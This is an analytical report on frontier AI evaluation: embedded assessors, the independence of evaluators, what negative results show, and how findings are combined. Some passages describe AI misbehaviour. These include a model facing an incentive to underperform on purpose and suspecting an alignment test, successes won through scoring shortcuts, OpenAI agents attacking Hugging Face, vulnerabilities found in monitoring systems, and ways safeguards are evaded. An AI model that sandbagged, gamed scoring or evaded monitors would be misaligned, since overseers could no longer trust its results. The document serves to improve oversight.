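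*Frontier AI Auditing* describes AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, so METR's review three months earlier presumably ranks no higher, even though METR saw unredacted documents. The later exercise at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 because it involved much deeper access. But it concentrated on one kind of risk, while AAL-2 calls for a more complete view of the company.

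### Working inside the company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that access similar to an employee's lets embedded assessors obtain new kinds of evidence. The assessors can examine live systems, read incident reports, question staff and follow up on anything unexpected while the people who understand it are nearby.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators any information they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, which the developer should share with them. They also list unannounced visits as an option, which would make it harder for a company to prepare a favourable picture but would be more disruptive.

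Anthropic's new arrangement with METR meets several of their recommendations. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that METR's staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's assessments. It can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified. METR is the only evaluator with these terms so far. Anthropic has placed others, including SecureBio, in a lower tier, where they do narrower reviews and need its permission to publish.

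OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research are more restrictive on interviews. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's announcement of a four-month pilot by a team of six. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

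This rule protects OpenAI from reports based on rumour or misunderstanding, but it also makes interviews less useful for checking the official account. If an employee told Apollo that a statement by OpenAI was wrong, Apollo would have to find other evidence or ask OpenAI to confirm its own mistake. OpenAI can request redactions, including of confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

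### When access produces evidence

Charnock and colleagues describe two early embedded assessments that allow a rough test of the claim by Brookings that access is not evidence.

In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too much material to examine themselves in the time available, so they had to delegate a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

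In an earlier and more successful assessment, one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The employee's access was limited in scope, but it allowed tests that could have proved Anthropic wrong.

The claim is therefore correct as a warning about counting laptops and office passes. But access still matters, because neither investigation could have happened without it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that even with well-designed tests, it is very difficult to ensure that researchers learn much beyond the test's specific settings. An assessor inside the company has the same problem, although watching models in ordinary use should reduce it.

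Evidence that convinces an assessor may also never reach anyone else. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. The November study of Anthropic is an example. Soon after METR published it, OpenAI released richer data on its own progress, and Mother Jones reports that a similar measure showed only a small acceleration. The two companies may really differ, or the studies may have measured progress differently. Outsiders can look for an explanation in OpenAI's data, but not in the data Anthropic withheld.

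Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, keep control of the wording and state whether any redactions are material to their conclusions. Such reports would help readers judge the evaluation process, but would not let them reanalyse unpublished data. For measurements that reveal little about how to build a model, publishing the data would be better than asking the public to trust another layer of reviewers.

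### Does dependence compromise assessors?

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. It warns that embedding assessors could make it seem normal for companies to set the terms of evaluation, and could narrow the purpose of evaluation to what developers find useful.

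METR's account of its four-company pilot gives this concern some support. Even if no one falsified a result, METR's relationship with the companies could affect what readers saw, because METR could let a redaction pass or leave out an awkward comparison.

A commenter on Buck's essay compared the situation to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron and did not want to lose a valuable client. The comparison is imperfect because METR takes no fee, but its need for access gives it a similar incentive. Buck agreed that the tension was concerning and said that Redwood Research was less exposed because it depends little on official relationships with developers.

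Personal ties can create pressure too. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of METR's November study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy to require anyone in that position to withdraw from the work. It said none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time, but acknowledged that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

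Supporters of embedded assessment reply that outsiders cannot investigate some of the most serious risks without cooperation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. An independent academic with access only to the released product would have no good way to study such risks.

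The record so far does not show that METR changed a conclusion to please a developer. In November it publicly questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed a threshold, even though Anthropic had the right to redact the review. However, METR has admitted to leaving out some criticisms, and readers cannot tell how many from the disagreements it publishes. Dependence on developers seems more likely to influence what assessors leave out than to make them say something false.

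Assessors also have to decide what to conclude when a company refuses access. If they make their best guess, a company with bad news is better off hiding it. If they assume the worst, their ratings may lose credibility. Buck cites AI Lab Watch, a project that rated Google poorly on security because the company had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then considered the ratings less credible. A reasonable compromise is to give a best estimate and list every request that the company refused.

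*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safeguards for auditors' independence, including disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also proposes standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. These measures would reduce the pressure on assessors, but a company could still refuse to give them access.

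Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Mother Jones considers the arrangement far from meeting the standards of independence for those examiners. The most important difference is that a bank cannot dismiss an examiner whose findings it dislikes, whereas METR's access still depends on company policy.

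## What a negative result shows

Much of the evidence that developers and assessors share comes from tests that found no problem. A system card may report that a model gave no harmful answers, or that it failed every hacking task. How much these results should reassure a reader depends mostly on how likely the test was to catch a real problem and whether anyone withheld less favorable results.

### Four situations that look alike

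Suppose Fernhill Labs, the invented evaluator, wants to know whether Alder-2 can break into computer systems. A reader who hasn't heard of any problem could be in any of four situations.

| Situation | What happened | What the reader learns about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Negative result | Fernhill ran 200 working tasks and Alder-2 solved none | It is lower than the reader thought, by an amount that depends on the test |
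| Inconclusive result | Fernhill ran the test, but its servers crashed during 120 of the tasks | Little |
| Missing result | Nobody ran the test | Nothing |
| Unpublished result | Fernhill ran the test, but nobody released the outcome | Nothing directly, though the silence may be a bad sign |

If a company usually announces good results but says nothing about a test it is known to have run, that is mild evidence that the result was bad.

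Testers can also mistake an inconclusive result for a negative one, because neither contains a positive finding. Pythia's official score of zero looked like a negative result until Batzner and colleagues noticed that the recorded answers were blank.

### What a clean run of trials rules out

Some tests measure how often a model does something harmful. If each trial has the same probability p of producing a harmful answer, and the trials are independent, the probability that n trials produce none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

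p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without a harmful answer, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 3%, and after 300 it is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the testers cannot establish that from these trials alone.

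*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to eight sets of test prompts. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect result on it leaves an upper bound of 0.14%, or about one harmful answer in 700. The bound is much higher for smaller sets. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would still have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts in a test called StrongREJECT. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%.

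Small failure rates matter because people use popular models so often. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. A result of 300 clean trials is compatible with as many as 10,000 failures in a million uses, and 100 clean trials with about 30,000. Testers would need about 300,000 clean trials to lower that maximum to ten failures in a million uses.

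The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. The same paper compares a strict definition, which covers only harmful answers, with broader ones that also count failures to refuse and, in the broadest, gibberish. Gemma, one of the models tested, almost never produced gibberish but failed to refuse 14% of the time. A report of "no failures" therefore needs to state which definition the testers used.

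This multiplication assumes that ordinary use resembles the test, which is rarely true. Most people never ask for anything dangerous. If only one query in 1,000 is a harmful request, a 1% failure rate on such requests means about ten failures in a million queries, not 10,000. But a determined attacker will keep rewording a request until something works, while a test usually has a fixed list of prompts. Even an attacker who learns nothing from earlier attempts, and has a 1% chance of success on each, would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300.

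The trials may not be independent either, as *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out. Suppose testers ask 60 questions five times each, and whether the model fails depends almost entirely on the question. The 300 answers then contain little more information than 60 would, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 5% than 1%. Adding new questions usually reduces this bound more than adding repetitions. Repetition is still useful because some questions produce an unsafe answer only very rarely. If the probability is one in a million per answer, ten answers to the same question would almost certainly all be safe.

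### How much a test could have detected

Counting trials works less well when the question is whether a model can do something at all. Alder-2 might fail 300 hacking tasks because it lacks the skill, or because Fernhill gave it the wrong tools. If the tools were wrong, running another 300 tasks the same way would add almost no evidence about its skill.

How much a negative result shows depends partly on how often the test would find the capability if the model had it. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and a test would detect it 60% of the time if it were present and give a false alarm 5% of the time if it were absent. Among 1,000 such models, about 200 would have the capability, and the test would miss 80 of them. Of the 800 without it, 760 would test negative. So 80 of the 840 models with a negative result would have the capability, which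 means a negative result lowers the probability from 20% to about 9.5%.

If the test would detect the capability 90% of the time, it misses only 20 of the 200 models. The chance that a model with a negative result has the capability is then 20 in 780, or about 2.6%. In general, if P is the probability before the test, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, the probability after a negative result is

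P(1 − D) / [P(1 − D) + (1 − P)(1 − F)]

The table gives the result for several detection rates, all with 5% false alarms.

| Detection rate | Remaining probability if experts started at 20% | Remaining probability if experts started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 15.6% | 42.4% |
| 60% | 9.5% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 9.5% |

A negative result doesn't lower the probability that a model has a capability if the test detects that capability no more often than it gives false alarms. The remaining doubt also depends on how likely the capability seemed before the test. A good test of a model that experts already suspected can leave as much doubt as a mediocre test of a model they thought was probably safe.

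Nobody knows these rates precisely for real tests, so the table is better for comparing tests than for calculating the risk from a particular model. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind a reassuring result. The evaluators must have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. Their tasks must be good enough substitutes for the dangerous activity that a model that fails the tasks could not succeed at the activity itself. They must also have drawn out the model's full ability.

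A weakness in any part of a test lowers the detection rate. For example, if the tasks have an 80% chance of capturing a dangerous ability, and the testers then have a 75% chance of drawing it out, the test detects the ability only 60% of the time. More careful elicitation could never raise that above 80%, because the tasks would still miss the ability in one case out of five.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions they make when testing for misuse by people. Testers can have advantages over the public, such as access to a version of the model without safety training and the ability to train it further. For a model that acts on its own, testers need to get close to the true limit of what it can do, and the model might use methods that no human would think of. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators halt development if a developer cannot justify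 its assumptions. That rule would be very demanding, since they also say many of the assumptions currently lack a good justification. They also propose, more modestly, that developers publish the assumptions and let outside experts review them, which would already make negative results much easier to judge.

### Weak elicitation and models that recognise a test

Recent results suggest that elicitation makes a large difference. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), UK AISI found that raising a model's budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A team that stopped at 10 million tokens could have recorded failures on tasks that an attacker with a larger budget would complete. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber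 tasks when the harness condensed earlier material to keep the important details available.

Testers who spend far more than any plausible attacker could may overstate the danger. The right budget depends on whether the concern is a lone amateur or a government, so a negative result needs a description of the attacker it applies to.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly. It still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a set of samples without this pressure. The suspicion may not be why it answered honestly, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what the model would do when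 it did not suspect a test. A reader would not have known this from the scores alone.

### What OpenAI asks evaluators to report

OpenAI asks evaluators to report, along with the score, which problems they checked for. Refusals, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance can all make a model look less capable than it is, so they matter most for a negative result about capabilities. A model can also score too highly because its training data included the answers or because it used a shortcut that was scored as a success. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from shortcuts.

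If a model saw the prompts from a test of whether it refuses harmful requests during training, the results can make it look safer than it is, because it may refuse all of those prompts and still comply with new ones.

OpenAI wants reports to include how many samples were affected by refusals, how the evaluators handled confirmed problems in the scoring, and how many attempts, tokens and hours the model had. It also wants testers to describe the result as a lower bound if performance was still improving when they stopped. Under this guidance, testers would often replace "the model could not complete the attack" with a less reassuring but more accurate statement like "the model did not complete the attack within 10 million tokens".

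The guidance comes from OpenAI, whose own models the evaluators test. OpenAI also asks them to use its Codex software for at least a baseline run. That is sensible if attackers would use the same software, but evaluators still need to try other setups. The guidance does not settle how to test for misalignment, where a model's awareness of being tested is hardest to deal with.

### A laboratory trial with no significant effect

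Statisticians call a result "null" when it shows no significant difference between groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a prominent example. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

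Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of the three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five people without (6.6%). This result does not rule out that the models helped. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher completion rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models that greatly reduced success and with models that more than doubled it.

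The trial had little power because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If a reader had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, a null result from a test with 36% power and a 5% false-positive rate would lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%.

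Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weak evidence of a modest benefit and somewhat stronger evidence against a very large one. Other measures also suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the model group than in the internet group. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, concludes with some confidence that the models did not have a large effect, but says that measuring the effect precisely would require a larger sample.

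In a survey, specialists and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The result shows that the 27% prediction was clearly too high. But the two predictions also imply that a model makes novices 2.25 times as likely to succeed, which remains possible because that ratio is inside the trial's interval.

How far a null result applies also depends on its cause. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that the models often gave wrong advice. This offers an alternative to the explanation that laboratory work depends on practical skill that people cannot learn from text. On one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Their notebooks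 showed that only 29 went on to use a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Some of the others might have failed at the practical work anyway, so the reanalysis cannot show how many would have succeeded with better advice. But models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes, which weakens the case for applying the null result to those models.

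*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for work done on computers. Across eight sets of biology problems, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two studies are compatible because this one measured answers to problems and the other measured physical results in a laboratory. Together they suggest that, at least in 2025, a model could help a novice a great deal with the thinking and much less with the laboratory work.

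Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so the novices were not using the models to their full ability. The same was probably true in the laboratory, where 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Because a trial of this kind measures the model and the user together, its null result is weak evidence about what a more skilled user could achieve.

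### Results before and after safeguards

A model can also get a low score because its safeguards worked. If a tester asks for instructions to make a chemical weapon and the model refuses, the tester doesn't learn whether the model knows how to make one. For this reason, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test models both with and without safeguards.

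They illustrated the point with four models from 2024. They estimated what the models knew using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. They then turned some of the questions into 39 openly dangerous requests to test the safeguards. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%.

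Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a similar compliance rate to o1 but got only 45% of the chemistry questions right. An attacker who found a way around the refusals would therefore get a considerably more knowledgeable assistant from o1, but someone who saw only the refusal results would think the two models posed about the same risk. The compliance rates are rough because they are based on only 39 requests, and Bowen and colleagues describe the exercise as an illustration, not a safety assessment.

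Attackers can get around safeguards by finding a jailbreak, training the refusals out of a model if the developer allows customers to train it, or stealing the weights. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with the skills can remove the safeguards. A negative result from testing a model with its safeguards in place therefore holds only for people who have to use the model through those safeguards, and only until someone defeats them.

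A brief negative statement can leave out which version of the model the developer tested. Meta reported in 2024 that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1, but did not make clear whether the model's safeguards were on. In a separate cybersecurity study, Meta described some models as "without guardrails" although they still refused some requests. If a model that is supposed to have no safeguards refuses a task, the tester should count that task as inconclusive.

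For a single release decision, a developer can reasonably rely on one convincing reason to consider a model safe, either that it cannot do anything dangerous or that it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers also need to plan. Testing the safeguards of a harmless model shows whether they are likely to be good enough for a more capable successor. Testing abilities without safeguards shows how bad a failure could be, and a developer that relies on refusals alone would not know how urgently to respond to a new jailbreak.

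### Why developers act when they "cannot rule out" a threshold

Developers could once easily get a convincing negative result in biology by giving a model a test of knowledge. If the model did worse than experts, it probably could not replace them. This no longer works, according to a post by one of the laboratory trial's researchers, published by METR (2026), because by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A high score does not prove that the model would help someone make a weapon, but the test can no longer rule it out.

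A laboratory trial could provide better evidence, but developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. One such trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

A developer with neither a strong negative result nor a positive one can make a precautionary classification. It says that it "cannot rule out" that the model has crossed a threshold, and applies the safeguards it would use if the model had. Anthropic, for example, says it treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, which is different from demonstrating that they have the capability.

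The argument for precaution is that failing to apply safeguards that are needed does much more harm than applying safeguards that are not. Suppose that a dangerous capability without safeguards would cause, on average, 20 times as much loss as applying the safeguards would, and that the safeguards would prevent all of that loss. Applying them is then worthwhile whenever the probability of the capability is above 5%. A negative result from the weaker test in the earlier example leaves a probability of 9.5%, so the developer should apply them. The probability after a negative result from the stronger test is 2.6%, so the developer could reasonably do without them. If the ratio were 100 instead of 20, the threshold would be 1%, and even the stronger test would not be enough to justify leaving the safeguards out.

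METR's post argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because filters for dangerous requests take months to develop and improve with use. However, the filters also block legitimate scientific questions. According to the post, a developer may sometimes run a somewhat higher risk for a few months during a trial, if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten the safeguards later. This would not work for a model with published weights, because the developer could not withdraw the model.

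A later reader might cite a precautionary classification as proof that the model had the capability, or the developer might stop testing for the capability because the safeguards are already in place. To prevent both mistakes, a system card could list the classification separately from the findings and state which test results would change it.

### Selective publication and preregistration

Even a sound negative result loses most of its value if someone selected it from a larger set. Suppose a developer commissions five tests, each of which would detect a capability 60% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time, with independent errors. It publishes one negative result and keeps the other four results private. If the model has the capability, at least one of the five tests will miss it 92% of the time, so the developer will nearly always have a negative result to publish. A reader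 who initially puts the probability that the model has the capability at 20%, and believes there was only one test, would lower it to 9.5%. If the reader knew how the developer had chosen the result, they would lower it only to about 19%.

If the developer published all five results, readers could assess them together, although several negative results from similar tests may share the same weakness.

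A team can report results selectively without being dishonest. It might try several harnesses, decide that the ones with alarming results were faulty, and report the rest. Outside researchers are tempted to favor alarming results, because finding a weakness usually attracts more attention than failing to find one. Published academic work could therefore make models look more dangerous than they are, while system cards could make them look safer. Reuel and colleagues note in *Evaluation Cards* that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations, which makes the gaps very hard to define.

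Preregistration reduces this problem. Researchers record what they will measure and how they will analyse it before a study begins, so readers can compare the plan with the published report. If the registration is public, readers can also ask what happened to a study that was never published.

Hong and colleagues registered their trial before the participants started work, and registered the detailed statistical plan before the analysts learned who had been in which group. Readers can therefore tell that the comparison of 5.2% with 6.6% was planned and that the estimate of 1.42 came from an analysis added later. After the trial ended, but before the analysts knew the groups, the researchers lowered the standard for success on one task because of a practical constraint in the experiment. Preregistration made this change easy for a critic to find and question.

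Public registration also gave some protection against suppression, because it would have left evidence that the trial existed if the advisory board had blocked the paper. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board, which authorised publication. Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

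Developers rarely have time for a registration as detailed as a clinical trial's, but a page might be enough. It could list the planned tests, the model version, the budget for each test and the score that would count as a positive result. If the plan contained sensitive details, the developer could publish only a checksum of the plan before testing and show the plan to trusted reviewers later. Evaluation Cards includes preregistration in its reporting framework but leaves the plans to separate registration systems.

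Researchers can also record their predictions in advance. The expert forecasts for the laboratory trial made its result more informative, because nobody could claim afterwards to have expected it. METR's post reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful.

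## How separate findings are combined into one judgement

After testing a model, a developer usually has a mixture of negative, positive and inconclusive results. It must use them to make a single decision, such as whether to add safeguards or delay the release. There are five main ways to do this, and developers often use more than one.

| Method | Inputs | Steps | Output | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
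| Threshold rule | Test results, with a cut-off for each | Compare each result with its cut-off | Safeguards or no safeguards | False alarms add up, or a cut-off measures the wrong thing |
| Expert judgement | All the evidence, including interviews and reviews | Experts weigh the findings and explain their reasons | A conclusion with reasons | Experts explain away unwelcome results |
| Weighted score | Scores on a common scale, with a weight for each | Multiply each score by its weight and add | One number | Good scores hide a dangerous one |
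| Probability model | A starting probability, each test's error rates, and how far the errors overlap | Update the probability after each result | A probability | The analyst counts overlapping evidence as independent |
| Safety case | A claim about safety and the findings | Divide the claim into smaller claims and support each | An argument that reviewers can challenge | The argument omits a risk or relies on an unstated assumption |

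### Threshold rules

Barnett and Thiergart describe how developers usually apply a threshold rule. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for the harmful activities, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes a step such as withholding it until the risk is dealt with.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. When OpenAI determined that its Astra models "may have" a Critical level of cyber capability, it required its strictest security for all work involving them. A significant number of jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to systems that met the new standard.

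A developer can write a threshold rule that requires safeguards if any test is positive, or one that lets it omit safeguards only if every test is negative. The two rules give the same answer when every test has a clear result, but they can differ when a test is missing or inconclusive. If a developer never tests whether its model can hack, and all its other tests are negative, the first rule lets it proceed without safeguards and the second does not. The second rule is safer because a developer can't avoid safeguards by skipping a test.

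Adding tests to a threshold rule catches more dangerous models but produces more false alarms. Take the test from the previous section, which detects a capability 60% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Among 1,000 models, of which 200 have the capability, one test catches 120 and raises 40 false alarms. If a developer runs five of these tests with independent errors and acts on any positive result, it catches 198 but raises 181 false alarms. If it acts only on two or more positive results, it catches 183 and raises 18 false alarms. Acting on any positive result would still lead to less total loss if, as in the earlier example, an unguarded capability causes 20 times as much loss as the safeguards.

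Developers also use threshold rules to prepare for future models. They look for a precursor, an ability that should appear before a dangerous one, and stop when they find it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the dangerous ability might not require the precursor, or that both might appear between two rounds of tests. They think developers cannot yet rigorously rule out either possibility.

### Expert judgement

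The method used to combine findings can change the judgement. In its 2026 system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2. Under an any-positive rule, with human performance as the cut-off on each automated test, either of two results would have placed the model above the threshold: it beat the human experts on the virology test, and it beat most of the human participants on the RNA prediction task.

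Anthropic instead gave most weight to its expert probing. This was reasonable, because CB-2 is about replacing a world-leading specialist, and a multiple-choice test measures only part of what such a specialist does. But a developer that is free to weigh its findings can nearly always think of a reason to discount an alarming one, and preregistration would make that harder.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI examine a harder version of this problem, in which AI agents produce much of the evidence that a new model is safe. They argue that people make systematic errors in judging some research questions, and that nobody has a clear test of whether the answers are right. They compare this with 19th-century physics, when scientists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" despite a lack of evidence. Experiments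 eventually corrected that belief, but a developer that wrongly judges a model to be safe may not discover the mistake until the model has caused serious harm.

### Weighted scores

A weighted score makes explicit how much each finding counts. Suppose Alder gives its own model, Alder-2, marks out of 100 for four kinds of safety: 99 for avoiding hate speech, 97 for privacy, 96 for bias and 40 for refusing to help with cyberattacks. With equal weights, the overall score is 83. A model that scored 83 on all four would get the same overall score, although it would be much less useful to a hacker. If cyberattacks had half the total weight, Alder-2's score would fall to about 69, so the choice of weights can decide whether a model looks safe.

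The weights used to combine findings should reflect how bad each kind of failure would be, but few tests give a sound basis for choosing them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers often can't tell whether going from 4 to 5 is the same increase in harm as going from 1 to 2, so an average of such ratings has no clear meaning.

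Weighted scores are most useful for tracking similar harms over time, for example whether a new version of a model gives fewer offensive answers. For more serious risks, a developer can also set a minimum score for each component, so that a good privacy score cannot make up for a failure on biological weapons.

### Probability models and pass rates

The previous section used a small probability model to lower the probability of a dangerous capability from 20% to 9.5% after one negative test. The model's inputs were a starting probability and the test's two error rates. To combine several tests, the analyst also needs to know how much their errors overlap.

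Benchmarks rarely supply these inputs. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) relied mainly or entirely on the share of trials a model passed or failed. They argue that the field treats these shares as calibrated probabilities when they are only observed frequencies. If a model fails 10 of 500 prompts, 2% is its failure rate on the prompts the benchmark's designers chose, not the probability of harm in ordinary use.

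Yu and colleagues combined failure rates with estimates of how common dangerous requests are, and found that systems with similar benchmark scores could differ about tenfold in estimated risk. Severity also matters, because halving a score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm. Yu and colleagues recommend that researchers call a pass rate an "observed frequency" and reserve "probability" for an estimate that accounts for uncertainty and conditions of use.

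### Adding a second negative test

Return to the 1,000 models, 200 of which have the capability. The first test clears 80 of these along with 760 harmless models, which is where the 9.5% comes from. Now suppose every model with a negative result takes a second test with the same error rates. If the errors are independent, the second test misses 40% of the remaining 80, or 32 models, and clears 722 of the 760 harmless ones. The probability after two negative results is

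32 / (32 + 722) ≈ 4.2%

But suppose the first test missed all 80 models because the testers used weak elicitation, and the second test misses the same 80 because it uses the same prompts and tools. If it also repeats the first test's false alarms, it clears the same 760 harmless models, and the second result leaves the probability at 9.5%.

Most pairs of tests fall in between. In an earlier example, tasks had an 80% chance of capturing a dangerous ability, and elicitation had a 75% chance of drawing it out. Suppose two tests use different tasks but the same elicitation method. That method fails on 50 of the 200 models with the ability, so both tests miss them. Of the other 150, each test misses 20%, and both tests miss the same six. In total, both tests miss 56 models. If the false alarms are independent, the probability that a model has the ability after two negative results is 56 in 778,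 or about 7.2%.

These differences could change a decision. In the earlier example about precaution, safeguards were worthwhile above a probability of 5%. A developer that assumed independence would get 4.2% and leave them out, but if elicitation was shared, the correct figure would be 7.2% and the safeguards would be worthwhile. If an analyst does not know how far the errors overlap, it is better to report the whole range, from 4.2% to 9.5%, than to assume independence without saying so.

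### What several similar tests are worth

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives a formula for larger groups of tests or reviewers. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two tests. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the tests always make the same ones. If each of n tests misses a problem with probability p, the variance of their average miss rate is

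(p(1 − p) / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

For m independent tests, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent tests the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of tests | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1 |

When the correlation between tests is r, they provide no more evidence than 1/r independent tests would, however many a developer adds. With a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 tests provide less evidence than two independent ones.

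The formula only approximates the chance that every test will miss the same problem. The two tests with shared elicitation have a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, so the formula counts them as 1.33 tests. Using that number in the probability calculation gives 7.3%, very close to the 7.2% found by counting. But with ten such tests, the formula gives a 19% chance that all of them miss a capability, while the true chance is 25%, because the shared elicitation method fails that often.

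Reliability engineers call a failure that affects several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. In the example, such failures account for 50 of each test's 80 misses. *Who Audits Whom* argues that once they are frequent enough, adding one reviewer with different weaknesses helps more than adding any number of similar reviewers. If each reviewer misses 10% of problems, two with independent errors will both miss only 1%. But if a shared component makes all similar reviewers miss the same 2%, a panel of them will miss at least 2%, however large it is.

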